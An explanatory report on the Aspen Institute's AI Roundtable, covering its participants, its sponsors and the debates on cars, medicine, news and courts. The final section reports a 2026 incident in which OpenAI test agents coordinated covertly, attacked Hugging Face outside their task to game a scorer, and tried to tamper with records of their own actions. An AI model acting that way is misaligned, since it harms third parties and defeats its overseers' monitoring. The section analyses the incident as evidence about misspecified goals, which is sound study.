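# The Aspen Institute Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence under Charles Firestone, 2016–2019

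## What was the Roundtable, and who took part?

The Aspen Institute Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence was a series of invitation-only meetings that began in August 2016. Some twenty to thirty technologists, executives, academics and public-interest advocates attended each meeting and spent two or three days discussing AI's likely effects on society and how to govern it. The Institute's Communications and Society Program (the Program) ran the series and published a report after every meeting. Charles Firestone, a communications lawyer, had directed the Program since 1989.

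### The host, the format and the moderator

The Aspen Institute is a non-profit organisation founded in 1949, with headquarters in Washington, D.C., and a campus in Aspen, Colorado. Much of its work involves bringing influential people together to talk; the Aspen Institute (2019) describes its method as "dialogue, leadership, and action". The Program was its arm for media and communications policy. It covered broadband, the management of radio spectrum, public diplomacy, racial inclusion and the future of public libraries, and only later took up AI. In 2013 it had held a conference on a related subject, inequality in the networked economy, which Firestone mentioned during a discussion of jobs at the 2016 meeting.

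David Bollier's *Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (2017), the report on the 2016 meeting, describes the format of most of the Program's conferences in a note at the back. About 25 leaders from different fields sit round a table, and a moderator steers them towards "specific conclusions and recommendations". A rapporteur, a writer who attends throughout, then summarises the discussion in a report, which the Program sends to policymakers and the press. Outsiders see only the report, and the Aspen Institute's announcement of the 2016 meeting, *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence*, called it a "private seminar".

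The best inside accounts of the meetings come from the guest scholars, early-career researchers whom the Program invited under a scheme for students of colour. The two in 2017 were Joy Buolamwini and J. Nathan Matias, who had just moved to Princeton after a doctorate at MIT. Buolamwini wrote in the Aspen Institute's *Aspen in the August of Artificial Intelligence* that she left "with more clarity than I expected and fewer answers than I had hoped". Matias (2017), in *Citizen Autonomy and Machine Intelligence*, recalls a briefing packet that paired stories by Ursula K. Le Guin with essays by Isaiah Berlin, John Stuart Mill and the moral philosopher Marina Oshana. He had attended other workshops where policy experts struggled to understand machine learning, and others where computer scientists lacked the vocabulary for ethics, and he thought this gathering unusual.

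Firestone trained as a lawyer. According to the Aspen Institute's biographical page *Charlie Firestone*, he studied at Amherst College and Duke Law School, worked as an appellate attorney at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, and then directed litigation for a public-interest law firm. He argued two cases before the US Supreme Court. In Los Angeles, he ran UCLA's communications law programme and became the first president of the city's Board of Telecommunications Commissioners. He had spent decades working on the regulation of earlier technologies before he came to AI, and some of his guests had similar backgrounds. Reed Hundt, who attended in 2017, was a former chairman of the FCC.

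### The meetings

Bollier was the rapporteur in 2016 and again in 2017, when he wrote *Artificial Intelligence, the Great Disruptor* (2018). *Leaders Envision New Metrics, Governance and Accountability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Aspen Institute's release announcing the 2019 report, names no author. But the 2020 report, Kristine Gloria's *Artificial Intimacy*, credits the 2019 report to Bollier in a list of earlier reports at the end. Gloria had worked on the series as a project manager since the first meeting.

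| | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–2 August | 6–8 August | 11–13 February | 11–13 January |
| Place | Aspen, Colorado | Aspen, Colorado | Santa Barbara, California | Santa Barbara, California |
| Theme | AI in cars, healthcare and journalism | Personal autonomy | Goals and metrics for a good society | Emotional bonds with machines |
| Sponsor | Ferro Institute | Ferro Institute | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
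| Stated number of participants | 22 | 30 | None in the announcement | 25 |
| Report | *Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* | *Artificial Intelligence, the Great Disruptor* | *Artificial Intelligence and the Good Society* | *Artificial Intimacy* |
| Rapporteur | David Bollier | David Bollier | David Bollier | Kristine Gloria |
| Published | January 2017 | February 2018 | June 2019 | April 2020 |

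The Roundtable did not meet in 2018, although the Program called the series annual. Eighteen months passed between the 2017 meeting and the next one.

### Who was in the room

Bollier's reports for 2016 and 2017 list the participants and the posts they held at the time. The 2016 list has 23 names, although the text gives a total of 22, and the 2017 list has 27, although the text gives 30. Both lists include Firestone and Bollier, without whom there are 21 people for 2016 and 25 for 2017.

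Eleven of the 21 participants in 2016 came from companies or investment firms, and several of them directed AI development. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Astro Teller ran X, Alphabet's workshop for long-shot projects. David Kenny ran Watson at IBM, and Lili Cheng was a general manager at Microsoft. Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the investor Antonio Gracias and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, also attended. Suleyman told the meeting that people resented AI partly because the decisions about what to build and on whom to use it were being made "perhaps by three or four people in this room and their teams".

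Six more participants in 2016 were academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Rao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Russell, who had co-written a paper on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, did not attend in 2017. The remaining four came from foundations and non-profit groups and included Walter Isaacson, the Aspen Institute's president. The list includes no government officials, although "government leaders" were promised in the announcement.

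That changed in 2017, when the participants included Terrell McSweeny, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition regulator. France Córdova directed the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in American universities. Matthew Lira advised the president on innovation, and Douglas Frantz was deputy secretary-general of the OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries. The business contingent shrank slightly, to ten of 25. It no longer included heads of big investment firms, but it had people from Intel, IBM and General Electric as well as founders of smaller companies, such as Joshua Browder of DoNotPay, a "robot lawyer" service.

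The 2017 meeting also included more people who worked to identify problems in AI systems already in use. Kate Crawford, who also worked for Microsoft Research, had co-founded AI Now, a New York University research group that studied the social effects of AI. Buolamwini, a graduate researcher at MIT, had founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in automated systems. Matias ran a non-profit that tested the effects of online platforms on the communities that used them.

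In 2017, Naveen Rao, who headed Intel's AI products group, presented a survey of coming applications based on Intel's own forecasts. Hundt, who sat on Intel's board, called the computing trends behind them "inevitable". Crawford objected that such accounts left out the several times AI had failed to deliver and lost its funding, and Buolamwini asked who had consented to any of it. In 2016, Teller had opened the session on self-driving cars when his company, Alphabet, was developing one. In both years, the Program asked people to introduce technologies their companies stood to profit from, but in 2017 it also invited people likely to push back.

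Apart from Firestone and Bollier, five people attended both meetings:

- Alberto Ibargüen, president of the Knight Foundation
- Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab
- Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group
- Father Eric Salobir, a Catholic priest who led an organisation named OPTIC
- Wendell Wallach, a scholar of technology ethics at Yale

None of the five worked for a technology company. IBM and McKinsey each sent a different person every time. What continuity the series had therefore came from its academics, foundations and advocates. Wallach spoke in 2016 about how hard it is to control a technology once it is entrenched, and he gave the opening presentation in 2017. Rotenberg was still attending in 2020.

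Much less is on record about 2019. The release, the event page and the Institute's summary of the report do not list the participants, and they identify only one attendee, the guest scholar De'Aira Bryant, a doctoral student in computing at Georgia Tech. In a post for the Aspen Institute, she describes participants from universities, government, law, technology and non-profits, but does not name any. The Aspen Institute's *2019 Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* had advertised employment, education and governance as the areas for discussion, but the groups Bryant saw form discussed employment, healthcare and governance.

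### Who paid

Michael Ferro, an investor, funded the 2016 and 2017 meetings through his Ferro Institute. He took part in 2016, when he was chairman of tronc, a media company. In the discussion of self-driving cars he sided with the developers, telling the room that the cars were coming and were "the right thing", but that "everyone fights the pioneers". Bollier printed the remark both in the text, where he introduced Ferro as tronc's chairman and "an investor and philanthropist", and as a display quotation. Firestone disclosed Ferro's funding separately, in the foreword. Ferro is not on the 2017 list, but two of the 25 participants were from tronc. Paul Blase managed its work on AI and data, and Natalie Bruss handled special projects.

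So the sponsor of a meeting on AI in journalism chaired a company in the news business, which is a plain conflict of interest. It need not have shaped the agenda, since the news media had been the Program's own subject for years. The McGovern Foundation, which paid in 2019 and 2020, was not neutral about the technology either. In the Aspen Institute's *Shared Futures*, the page for a 2025 event that the foundation co-hosted, it describes its purpose as "advancing artificial intelligence and data science solutions" for the public good.

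### How to read a rapporteur's report

Bollier's 2017 and 2018 reports open with the same notice that comments not attributed to a particular person should not be taken as the views of any participant or as endorsed by one. Firestone repeats the point in his forewords, calling the text "the rapporteur's distillation of the dialogue". The format aims at recommendations, but they do not bind anyone who attended.

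Some parts of a report are therefore better evidence of the discussion than others. A quotation attributed to a named person is fair evidence of what that person argued. When Bollier writes, near the end of the report on 2017, that there was "broad agreement" on the need for interdisciplinary research, he is giving his own impression, and he offers no count. The closing sections are also his own. He also added material that the participants had not discussed. His chapter on the August 2016 discussion of cars covers a federal decision from that September, and the notes to the report on August 2017 cite newspaper articles from November.

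Bollier had worked for Congress, the federal auto-safety agency and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He had also co-founded Public Knowledge, a group that defends the public's interest in internet and copyright policy, and written several books on resources held in common. When an unattributed passage favours public oversight of industry, it may therefore reflect the participants' views or Bollier's own. One example is the conclusion of the 2017 report, which warns that the benefits of AI "could well be eclipsed" without trusted governance.

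The Program's staff did not always make clear whose views they were reporting. The Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (2017), a web post that shares its title with the report, credits "Bollier and participants" with the judgement that AI had reached an inflection point requiring new thinking about governance. In the report, Bollier makes that judgement in his conclusion and does not attribute it to any named participant. In the staff's review of the following year, the Aspen Institute's *Identifying a Meaningful AI Future* (2017), they attributed to "one participant" three challenges that Wallach had set out in his opening talk.

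### The handover to Aspen Digital

In December 2019 the Institute announced that it was combining the Program with its cybersecurity programme and its Center for Urban Innovation. It chose Vivian Schiller, a former chief executive of the American public broadcaster NPR, to lead them. She arrived in January 2020, the month Firestone moderated the fourth meeting, in Santa Barbara. By the time the report came out in April, the Program had been renamed Aspen Digital. Schiller wrote the report's opening letter and thanked Firestone in it for his thirty years as director. He then became founding president of the Rose Bowl Institute, which promotes sportsmanship and citizenship, and stayed until December 2023, according to his USC biography. Schiller has since become chief executive of the McGovern Foundation, which sponsored the Santa Barbara meeting, according to MIT's *Vivian Schiller*.

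The 2020 meeting was about "artificial intimacy", and Gloria organises her report around an argument by Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT. Turkle argued that people attribute personhood to a machine that behaves as though it cares, even if it does not look human. She feared that this "pretend-empathy" exploits a deep human readiness to form attachments, and that people will come to accept it in place of the more demanding empathy they need from one another.

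## What did the reports say about AI in cars, medicine, news and the courts?

The 2016 participants discussed cars, medicine and journalism, and the 2017 participants spent part of their time on courts and policing. The discussion of cars went into the most detail about how the technology works, because Teller could describe what his own engineers had tried.

### Cars

Teller argued for self-driving cars mainly on safety grounds. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, he said, and aeroplanes "already fly themselves". Bollier cites two University of Texas researchers, who estimated that fewer deaths, lower fuel use and shorter journeys would save more than $37 billion if a tenth of vehicles drove themselves, and $447 billion if nine-tenths did.

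"Self-driving" can mean very different things for the person inside. The Society of Automotive Engineers published a scale in 2014 that separates them:

| Level | Name | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls its speed | Drive, with some help |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly |
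| 3 | Conditional automation | Drives itself in limited settings, such as motorways | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | High automation | Drives itself within set areas or conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Full automation | Drives itself anywhere, in any conditions | Nothing |

Google first worked on a car that would hand control back to a person when it needed help. Teller said that the company gave this up about four years before the meeting because its engineers could not rely on their own testers to keep watching the road. It then built a prototype without a steering wheel, which Teller said was the only way to stop his engineers from counting on a person to step in.

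Russell had come to a similar view in the 1990s, when he worked on automated vehicles and saw no workable stage between smart cruise control and full autonomy. He blamed Tesla for blurring the difference between the two. The company had named its system Autopilot, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had compared future cars to lifts, which no longer need an operator. Some of Tesla's test users had climbed into the back seat, according to Teller, who thought this reckless and perhaps criminal. Bollier treats Autopilot as a Level 3 system, in which the person in the seat is a backup, but it was Level 2, so that person was still the driver.

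Others thought people could learn to share the driving with the car. Ito owned a Tesla and said he knew exactly when to switch the assistance on and off. Kambhampati wanted designers to find a better way to hand control to the driver than a buzzer and an order to pay attention. But Stuart Frankel, who ran the software company Narrative Science, expected drivers' skills to decay, as he said younger airline pilots' skills had.

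Later events have mostly supported Teller and Russell's views. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name Autopilot misled buyers.

Russell and Teller disagreed about what to do next. Russell pointed out that American regulators approved automated landings only after forty years of step-by-step trials, and he thought it unreasonable to jump straight to Level 4 automation. Teller put more trust in the data from over two million miles of test driving.

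Participants also debated whether good driving consists of following rules at all. Wallach gave the example of four cars reaching a four-way stop at the same moment. The drivers settle who goes first with a glance, a nod or a nudge forward, and nobody knew how to program that. Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the MIT Media Lab, preferred to see the car as one member of a team that includes its passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. "I can't signal to it," she said, and she could not read what it might be signalling to her. Ito added that driving customs differ from country to country, so a car trained in England might need to be quarantined before it drove abroad.

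Teller called these "temporary problems". His engineers already spent much of their time on cases such as a cyclist waving a hand, and he thought people would learn what to expect from the cars within about twenty years. He admitted that in the meantime Google's cars made the people around them dangerous by obeying the traffic laws, because people don't expect cars to obey them.

He dismissed the well-known puzzle in which a car must hit either a baby carriage or a group of nuns as "nonsense" that misrepresents how AI works, and said that no examiner puts that question to a learner driver. Salobir agreed that it was unrealistic, because a human driver in that position acts on instinct and makes no moral choice. Teller replied that it is then immoral for humans to drive if a machine could do it more safely. Wallach thought the puzzle had a practical side. A car programmed to sacrifice its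 passengers might save lives in a very rare accident but lead to far more deaths overall, because people would refuse to buy it and would go on driving themselves.

In a passage on lorries, Bollier cites a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley of "completely autonomous capability by 2022 and massive market penetration by 2026". The prediction about capability was wrong if it meant Level 5 but roughly right if it meant Level 4, since Google's project, renamed Waymo, had opened a service in Phoenix in 2020 with nobody in the driver's seat. By 2025 Waymo was also selling driverless rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The prediction about market penetration was far too optimistic. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in late 2025, in a country with well over 250 million vehicles. The lorry company Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas only in spring 2025, and within weeks it put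 an observer back in the cab at the request of the lorry's manufacturer.

Waymo's cars have kept their steering wheels, and its staff advise remotely when a car cannot interpret a scene. Teller was right that the person in the driver's seat was the weak point, but Waymo still relies on some human help.

### Medicine

Huber's company, Grail, planned to detect cancer from a blood sample before the patient had symptoms. Doctors grade a cancer from stage I, when it is small and confined to one organ, to stage IV, when it has spread to distant parts of the body. Huber said that 80 to 90% of patients can be cured if doctors find the disease at stage I or II, and that the odds reverse at stages III and IV. He hoped early detection would raise the cure rate to 95 or even 99%. He also expected savings, because a $500 test and $20,000 of early surgery might replace $2.7 million of futile late treatment.

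The method depends on fragments of genetic material that tumours shed into the blood. A tube may hold only a handful of these molecules, so Grail sequenced each sample very deeply, producing about a terabyte of data, and used machine learning to look for patterns. Huber wanted the test to detect a cancer, locate it, judge how fast it was growing and help doctors choose a treatment. Galleri, the test that Grail now sells, does the first two. Its software reads the pattern of methyl groups, small molecules attached to DNA that help to switch genes off. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains that cancer changes this pattern in ways that also indicate the organ where it began.

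Such work needs a lot of patient data, and Huber complained that American records sat in "tiny different pools". Russell, who also held a post in neurosurgery, said his colleagues had needed three years to get legal permission to use data from their own intensive care unit. The makers of monitoring equipment would not share its data with researchers. Suleyman wanted patients to be able to approve each research use of their records and to withdraw consent, while others thought public bodies such as the Veterans Administration should simply use the data. Huber thought American healthcare also had the wrong incentives, because late treatment was more profitable than prevention. He said this was why Grail was running its data trials in Britain.

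The big test of his idea took place there too. According to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026), researchers working with the National Health Service enrolled 142,250 people in England, aged 50 to 77 and without symptoms, and randomly assigned them either to have the Galleri test or to have their blood samples stored. The researchers took blood from both groups three times, about a year apart, and both groups kept their usual screening. Levin-Scherz's *Grail multicancer early detection test* (2026) reports that the researchers hoped for 20% fewer stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 types of cancer.

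Late-stage diagnoses were 3% more common in the tested group, a difference well within chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% fewer to 14% more). Stage IV diagnoses were 14% less common overall, and the gap widened from 9% in the first round to 22% in the second and 26% in the third. Early diagnoses, at stages I and II, rose by 16%. Stage III diagnoses also rose, by enough to cancel out the fall at stage IV.

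Harpal Kumar, Grail's chief scientific officer, argues that some of the extra stage III cancers would otherwise have reached stage IV, and that similar cancers in the untested group have not been diagnosed yet. If so, the result should improve with time. According to the trial's website, NHS-Galleri, another analysis will include 12 more months of data. The fall in stage IV cancers is encouraging but weak evidence for now, because its confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and statisticians treat a secondary result with caution when a trial has missed its main goal.

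Levin-Scherz cites an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that gives an "unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. The journal published the main results in September 2026, and a companion paper in *Nature Medicine* covers accuracy. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) summarises both papers. The test found about a third of all cancers and 55% of cancers of the 12 selected types. Of the 1,801 people with a positive result, 937 had cancer.

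These figures fall well short of what Huber had in mind, because the test misses two-thirds of cancers. His survival figures also proved less than he thought. Patients diagnosed early live longer after diagnosis partly because their survival is counted from an earlier date, and partly because screening tends to catch slow-growing tumours. To know whether the test saves lives, researchers have to compare deaths between the two groups, which they plan to do in a few years. They counted 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the other, and The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* notes that some of the cancers the test found might never have caused harm.

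Americans can already buy Galleri, usually for $700 or more. Grail (2026) announced that advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted in favour of approving it on 23 September 2026, although McGill University describes a divided panel and one member who changed his vote twice. ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026) reported that the company had submitted only the first year of data from the British trial. On 9 October, with approval still pending, The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reported that Anthony Letai, the director of the National Cancer Institute, had said the data did not support widespread use.

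### News

In the session on journalism, Firestone said that the unit of commerce in news "has gone from the publication or broadcast outlet, to the story", just as people who used to buy albums now buy songs. Search engines and social networks pick stories out and recombine them, often without paying for the reporting. A newspaper could once use its popular pages to support its coverage of local government, but when each story has to attract its own clicks, the serious stories struggle. Ferro called them the "broccoli" and thought that governments might have to subsidise them, but several participants said subsidies would only produce bad newspapers.

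Ferro had promised to find new ways to pay for serious journalism. His company sold the *Los Angeles Times* in 2018, and the hedge fund Alden Global Capital bought what remained of the company in 2021.

Bollier wrote that AI made the trouble worse in two ways. The first was that software that learns what each reader likes will tend to filter out unfamiliar views and complicated reporting. One participant thought that Facebook's automated feed already had more influence on public conversation than the *New York Times*. The second was bots, automated accounts that pose as people. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that they "weaponize" AI by repeating the same falsehoods, since people tend to believe what they hear often. Three months later, the American presidential election made this a national concern. But Riedl may have blamed machines too much. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of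 MIT found in 2018 that bots on Twitter spread true and false stories at about the same rate, and that the false ones travelled further because of people.

Cheng told the meeting about Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl. Microsoft had released it on Twitter after successful trials of similar software in China and Japan. Users fed it racist and antisemitic remarks, it repeated them, and Microsoft quickly withdrew it. Bollier dates the release to May 2016, but it was in March.

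Teller suggested software might remove the worst 10 or 20% of hate speech, and Suleyman said DeepMind was working on a "respect engine" to do this. That raised the question of who would control such a filter and whether governments would use it to suppress ideas they disliked. Some participants also wanted an automatic fact-checker. The technologists warned that one would be very hard to build, and Kenny thought the real obstacle was psychological, because people do not want to hear that what they like to read is wrong.

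The 2016 examples of AI that writes news were programs that turned figures into routine text, such as company earnings reports and summaries of fantasy sports games. In 2024, Google began putting AI-written summaries above many of its search results, and chatbots now answer questions about the news directly. Firestone's argument now applies at a still smaller scale, because a reader can get a fact from a story without opening it.

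### Courts and policing

COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A Wisconsin prosecutor used a high score to argue that a man was dangerous, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Northpointe kept the formula secret. Salobir told the 2017 meeting that with such tools "we move from a justice of consequences to a justice of correlation". The state's supreme court had upheld the sentence in 2016, on condition that judges receive written warnings about the score's limits.

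Bollier's report takes its evidence of bias from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 examined risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated nearly 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with under 24% of white defendants. Bollier leaves out the reply from Northpointe, the program's developer, that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

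Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 do. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, the program wrongly flags 20 of 50 in the first group (40%) and only 8 of 80 in the second (10%). When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect score can be equal in all these respects, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters. Rotenberg made the related point at the meeting that data can help to reveal bias, but anyone who builds a rule into software also builds in a value judgement.

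Jean-François Gagné, who ran the Canadian company Element AI, was more hopeful. He said AI opens up "the possibility for more fairness" if it supplements human decisions in cases with more variables than a brain can hold. McSweeny answered with mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences, an example of how taking away discretion could do more harm than the bias it was supposed to cure. She said lawmakers had meant the sentences to remove the bias of individual judges, and the result was the loss of "an entire generation of mostly men of color".

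Gagné wanted AI to advise judges, while McSweeny feared it would replace their discretion. The effect of such advice depends largely on how judges use it. One participant said that judges were not unhappy to pass responsibility to a machine. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores at sentencing, and found that judges often departed from the recommendations, particularly to be lenient to the young. The scores did not detectably reduce either imprisonment or reoffending. These results fall short of what Gagné hoped for, but they do not look like the automatic justice McSweeny feared.

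Police forces were using similar predictions to decide whom to watch. Crawford cited a study by the research organisation RAND of Chicago's "heat list", which named people the police thought likely to be involved in a shooting. She said the list had done nothing to reduce crime and had increased the harassment of people on it. The RAND researchers had examined a 2013 pilot with 426 names. They found that people on the list were as likely to be shot as similar people who were not on it, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Crawford was right about the lack of benefit, but "harassment" was her interpretation of the finding about arrests. The police had also received little guidance on how to use the list, so the pilot tested Chicago's policing more than prediction in general. The city dropped the list in 2019.

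In the Houston case, the school district rated teachers with a company's secret formula, based on their pupils' test scores, and could use the ratings to dismiss them. The teachers' union sued in 2014. In May 2017 a federal trial court in Houston found that the scheme might violate the teachers' constitutional right to due process, because they had no way to check their scores. The ruling only allowed that part of their claim to proceed, and it bound no other court. Bollier wrongly attributes it to the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, whose decisions bind federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The district settled in October, two months after the Aspen meeting, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

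## What did the organisers and participants think was dangerous about AI?

Isaacson, the Institute's president, opened the 2016 meeting by asking whether machines will replace people or augment their abilities. He leaned towards augmentation. Firestone's few statements on the subject concern institutions, work and who benefits. Some guests had other fears, such as a machine that faithfully pursues the wrong goal.

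### The organisers

Isaacson, who had written a history of computing and a biography of Steve Jobs, traced his question back to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace, whom many regard as the first programmer, argued that a computing machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. By the 1970s, in Isaacson's telling, Bill Gates expected machines to match people and eventually make them unnecessary, while Jobs and the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart expected more from people and machines working together. Isaacson sided with Jobs and Engelbart, though he admitted, "I don't know how the story ends." He also said that some serious economists, including Larry Summers, now doubted that technology would create as many jobs as it destroyed.

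Rotenberg gave the 2017 meeting a well-known example of augmentation. In an online chess tournament open to grandmasters, programs, and teams of people and programs, the mixed teams did best, and a lower-ranked player who knew how to work with computers won. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom improves their play.

Firestone's own view is harder to identify, because he mostly wrote as a host summarising his guests. In his foreword to the first report he called AI's effects on society "generally unknown", and he credited the participants with the view that it threatens accepted ideas about work, ethics and regulation. In his second foreword he asked how far AI would change basic institutions and daily habits. He was most direct in June 2019, when he told the Aspen Institute's press office that AI's advances could bring "unintended consequences, or control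 by bad actors", and that it was essential to balance innovation against such harms. Even this may not be purely his own view, since the Institute's web page for the 2019 report attributes the same worries to "many" people in almost the same words. Bryant, that year's guest scholar, went further in her post for the Institute, asking whether AI would lead humanity "down a path of ethical destruction".

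Firestone was interested in inequality before the 2016 meeting, where he brought up an earlier Program conference called "Power-Curve Society". Bollier dates the conference to 2013, but it took place in August 2012, according to the Aspen Institute's summary, and the report came out the following February. The title refers to a distribution of income in which a few people take most of the money, unlike a bell curve, where most people earn something near the average. If ten people share $1,000 and one gets $910, the average is still $100, but the other nine have $10 each.

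Bollier was the rapporteur at that conference too, and he wrote the passage on inequality that he reprints in the 2016 report. On his blog, he explains the argument that a networked economy makes buying and selling easier but needs fewer workers, at lower pay. Firestone chose to hold a meeting on this and thought it relevant to AI, which is good evidence of what concerned him but not of what he concluded.

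### The closing debate of 2016

Hoffman began the last session by describing two futures. In one, AI cures diseases and frees people from want, as in *Star Trek*. In the other, a few owners use it to manage a large class of serfs. He expected turning points within ten years that could lead to either, and he wanted to "get to the good solutions faster as a way to avoid dystopia". He was wary of government regulation, which he thought made the bad outcomes more likely.

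Teller agreed and gave the best argument for speed. He said that people who want to misuse AI will not slow down, so a pause by responsible developers would hand those people the lead and make the world less safe.

Russell answered that bad people are only part of the problem, because there are also "good guys accidentally doing bad". He took the idea from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener had warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt need to be certain they have given it the goal they actually want.

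Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the example of an automated bottle factory. To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose that a bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 20, and that customers will buy 1,000 a day. The owner wants profit but programs the factory to make as many bottles as possible. It makes 5,000 a day, so he spends $500, earns $200 and loses $300. If he checks his accounts only after 180 days, he has lost $54,000. A faster factory that makes 10,000 bottles a day would lose him $144,000 in the same time. These losses occur even though nobody is malicious and nothing has broken down. They grow with the machine's ability, which is why Russell did not think that being first to build advanced AI was enough.

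Wiener also explained why people might fail to step in. A machine can act faster than its operators can understand what it is doing, so they may realise too late that they should have switched it off. He rejected the assumption, close to Lovelace's, that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it, since programs that learned to play draughts could already beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

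Russell wanted AI researchers to treat safety as part of their own subject, and he pointed out that much nuclear fusion research is on containment. Fusion researchers contain the hot gas mainly because the reaction stops if it escapes, though Bollier presents their work as an example of scientists' ethical concern. The practical reason makes the comparison more useful to Russell, because a machine that pursues the wrong purpose is an engineering failure, whatever one thinks of its ethics.

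Hoffman and Teller could accept all of this and still want careful people in the lead. They disagree with Russell about whether those people would know how to build a safe system when they got there, and whether a race would leave them time to find out.

Gracias compared AI with nuclear power and weapons in reply to Teller, who expected competition to keep AI companies in check, as it had in cars and computer chips. Gracias thought consumer markets were the wrong comparison for a technology that could let governments or other groups interfere with each other in ways that were "basically undetectable". Ito disagreed slightly. He recalled that the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 had given small businesses a kind of accounting that only large firms used to provide, and thought a good enough interface might spread AI just as widely.

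Rotenberg feared a "dystopia that appears to be a utopia". His example was the film *Gattaca*, in which genetic testing works very well and determines what each person may become. The other speakers' safeguards would help little in such a society, because the technology works as its makers intend and many people are glad to have it.

### The evidence of 2026

Hoffman's ten years ended in August 2026. Late that month, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about an incident that closely resembles what Russell described. The investigators studied agents, which are copies of a language model that work through a task in many steps, issue computer commands and write out their reasoning as they go.

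In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to use a known software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

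Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had quickly found a way to work out the flags by cheating, but they had read the published paper on the test and inferred that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

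This is the same problem as in the bottle factory. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. OpenAI compares them to an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, without finishing the race. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the evidence doesn't suggest much malice towards people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

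Wiener's point about speed also holds up. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its importance. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own research computers. Staff made the connection with Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the days-long hack.

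Suleyman had told the 2016 meeting to stop talking about AI as if it had a will of its own. "We are the ones who decide when to deploy AI systems," he said. People at OpenAI decided to run the test with reduced safeguards, and they remain responsible for it. But OpenAI describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed", so people can decide when to deploy a system without controlling what it does.

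The incident is limited as evidence because the agents were supposed to be hacking something, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never joined the message board. OpenAI also set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. But METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder.

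Part of Teller's argument still holds. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, to be able to do the same soon. If so, a pause by one careful developer would not remove the danger. This forecast also fits Ito's expectation of wide access better than Gracias's comparison with nuclear weapons, whose materials governments can guard. But OpenAI is one of the developers that Teller would have wanted in the lead, and it now says it must keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, including by "pacing capabilities when needed", which Hoffman and Teller did not allow for in 2016.

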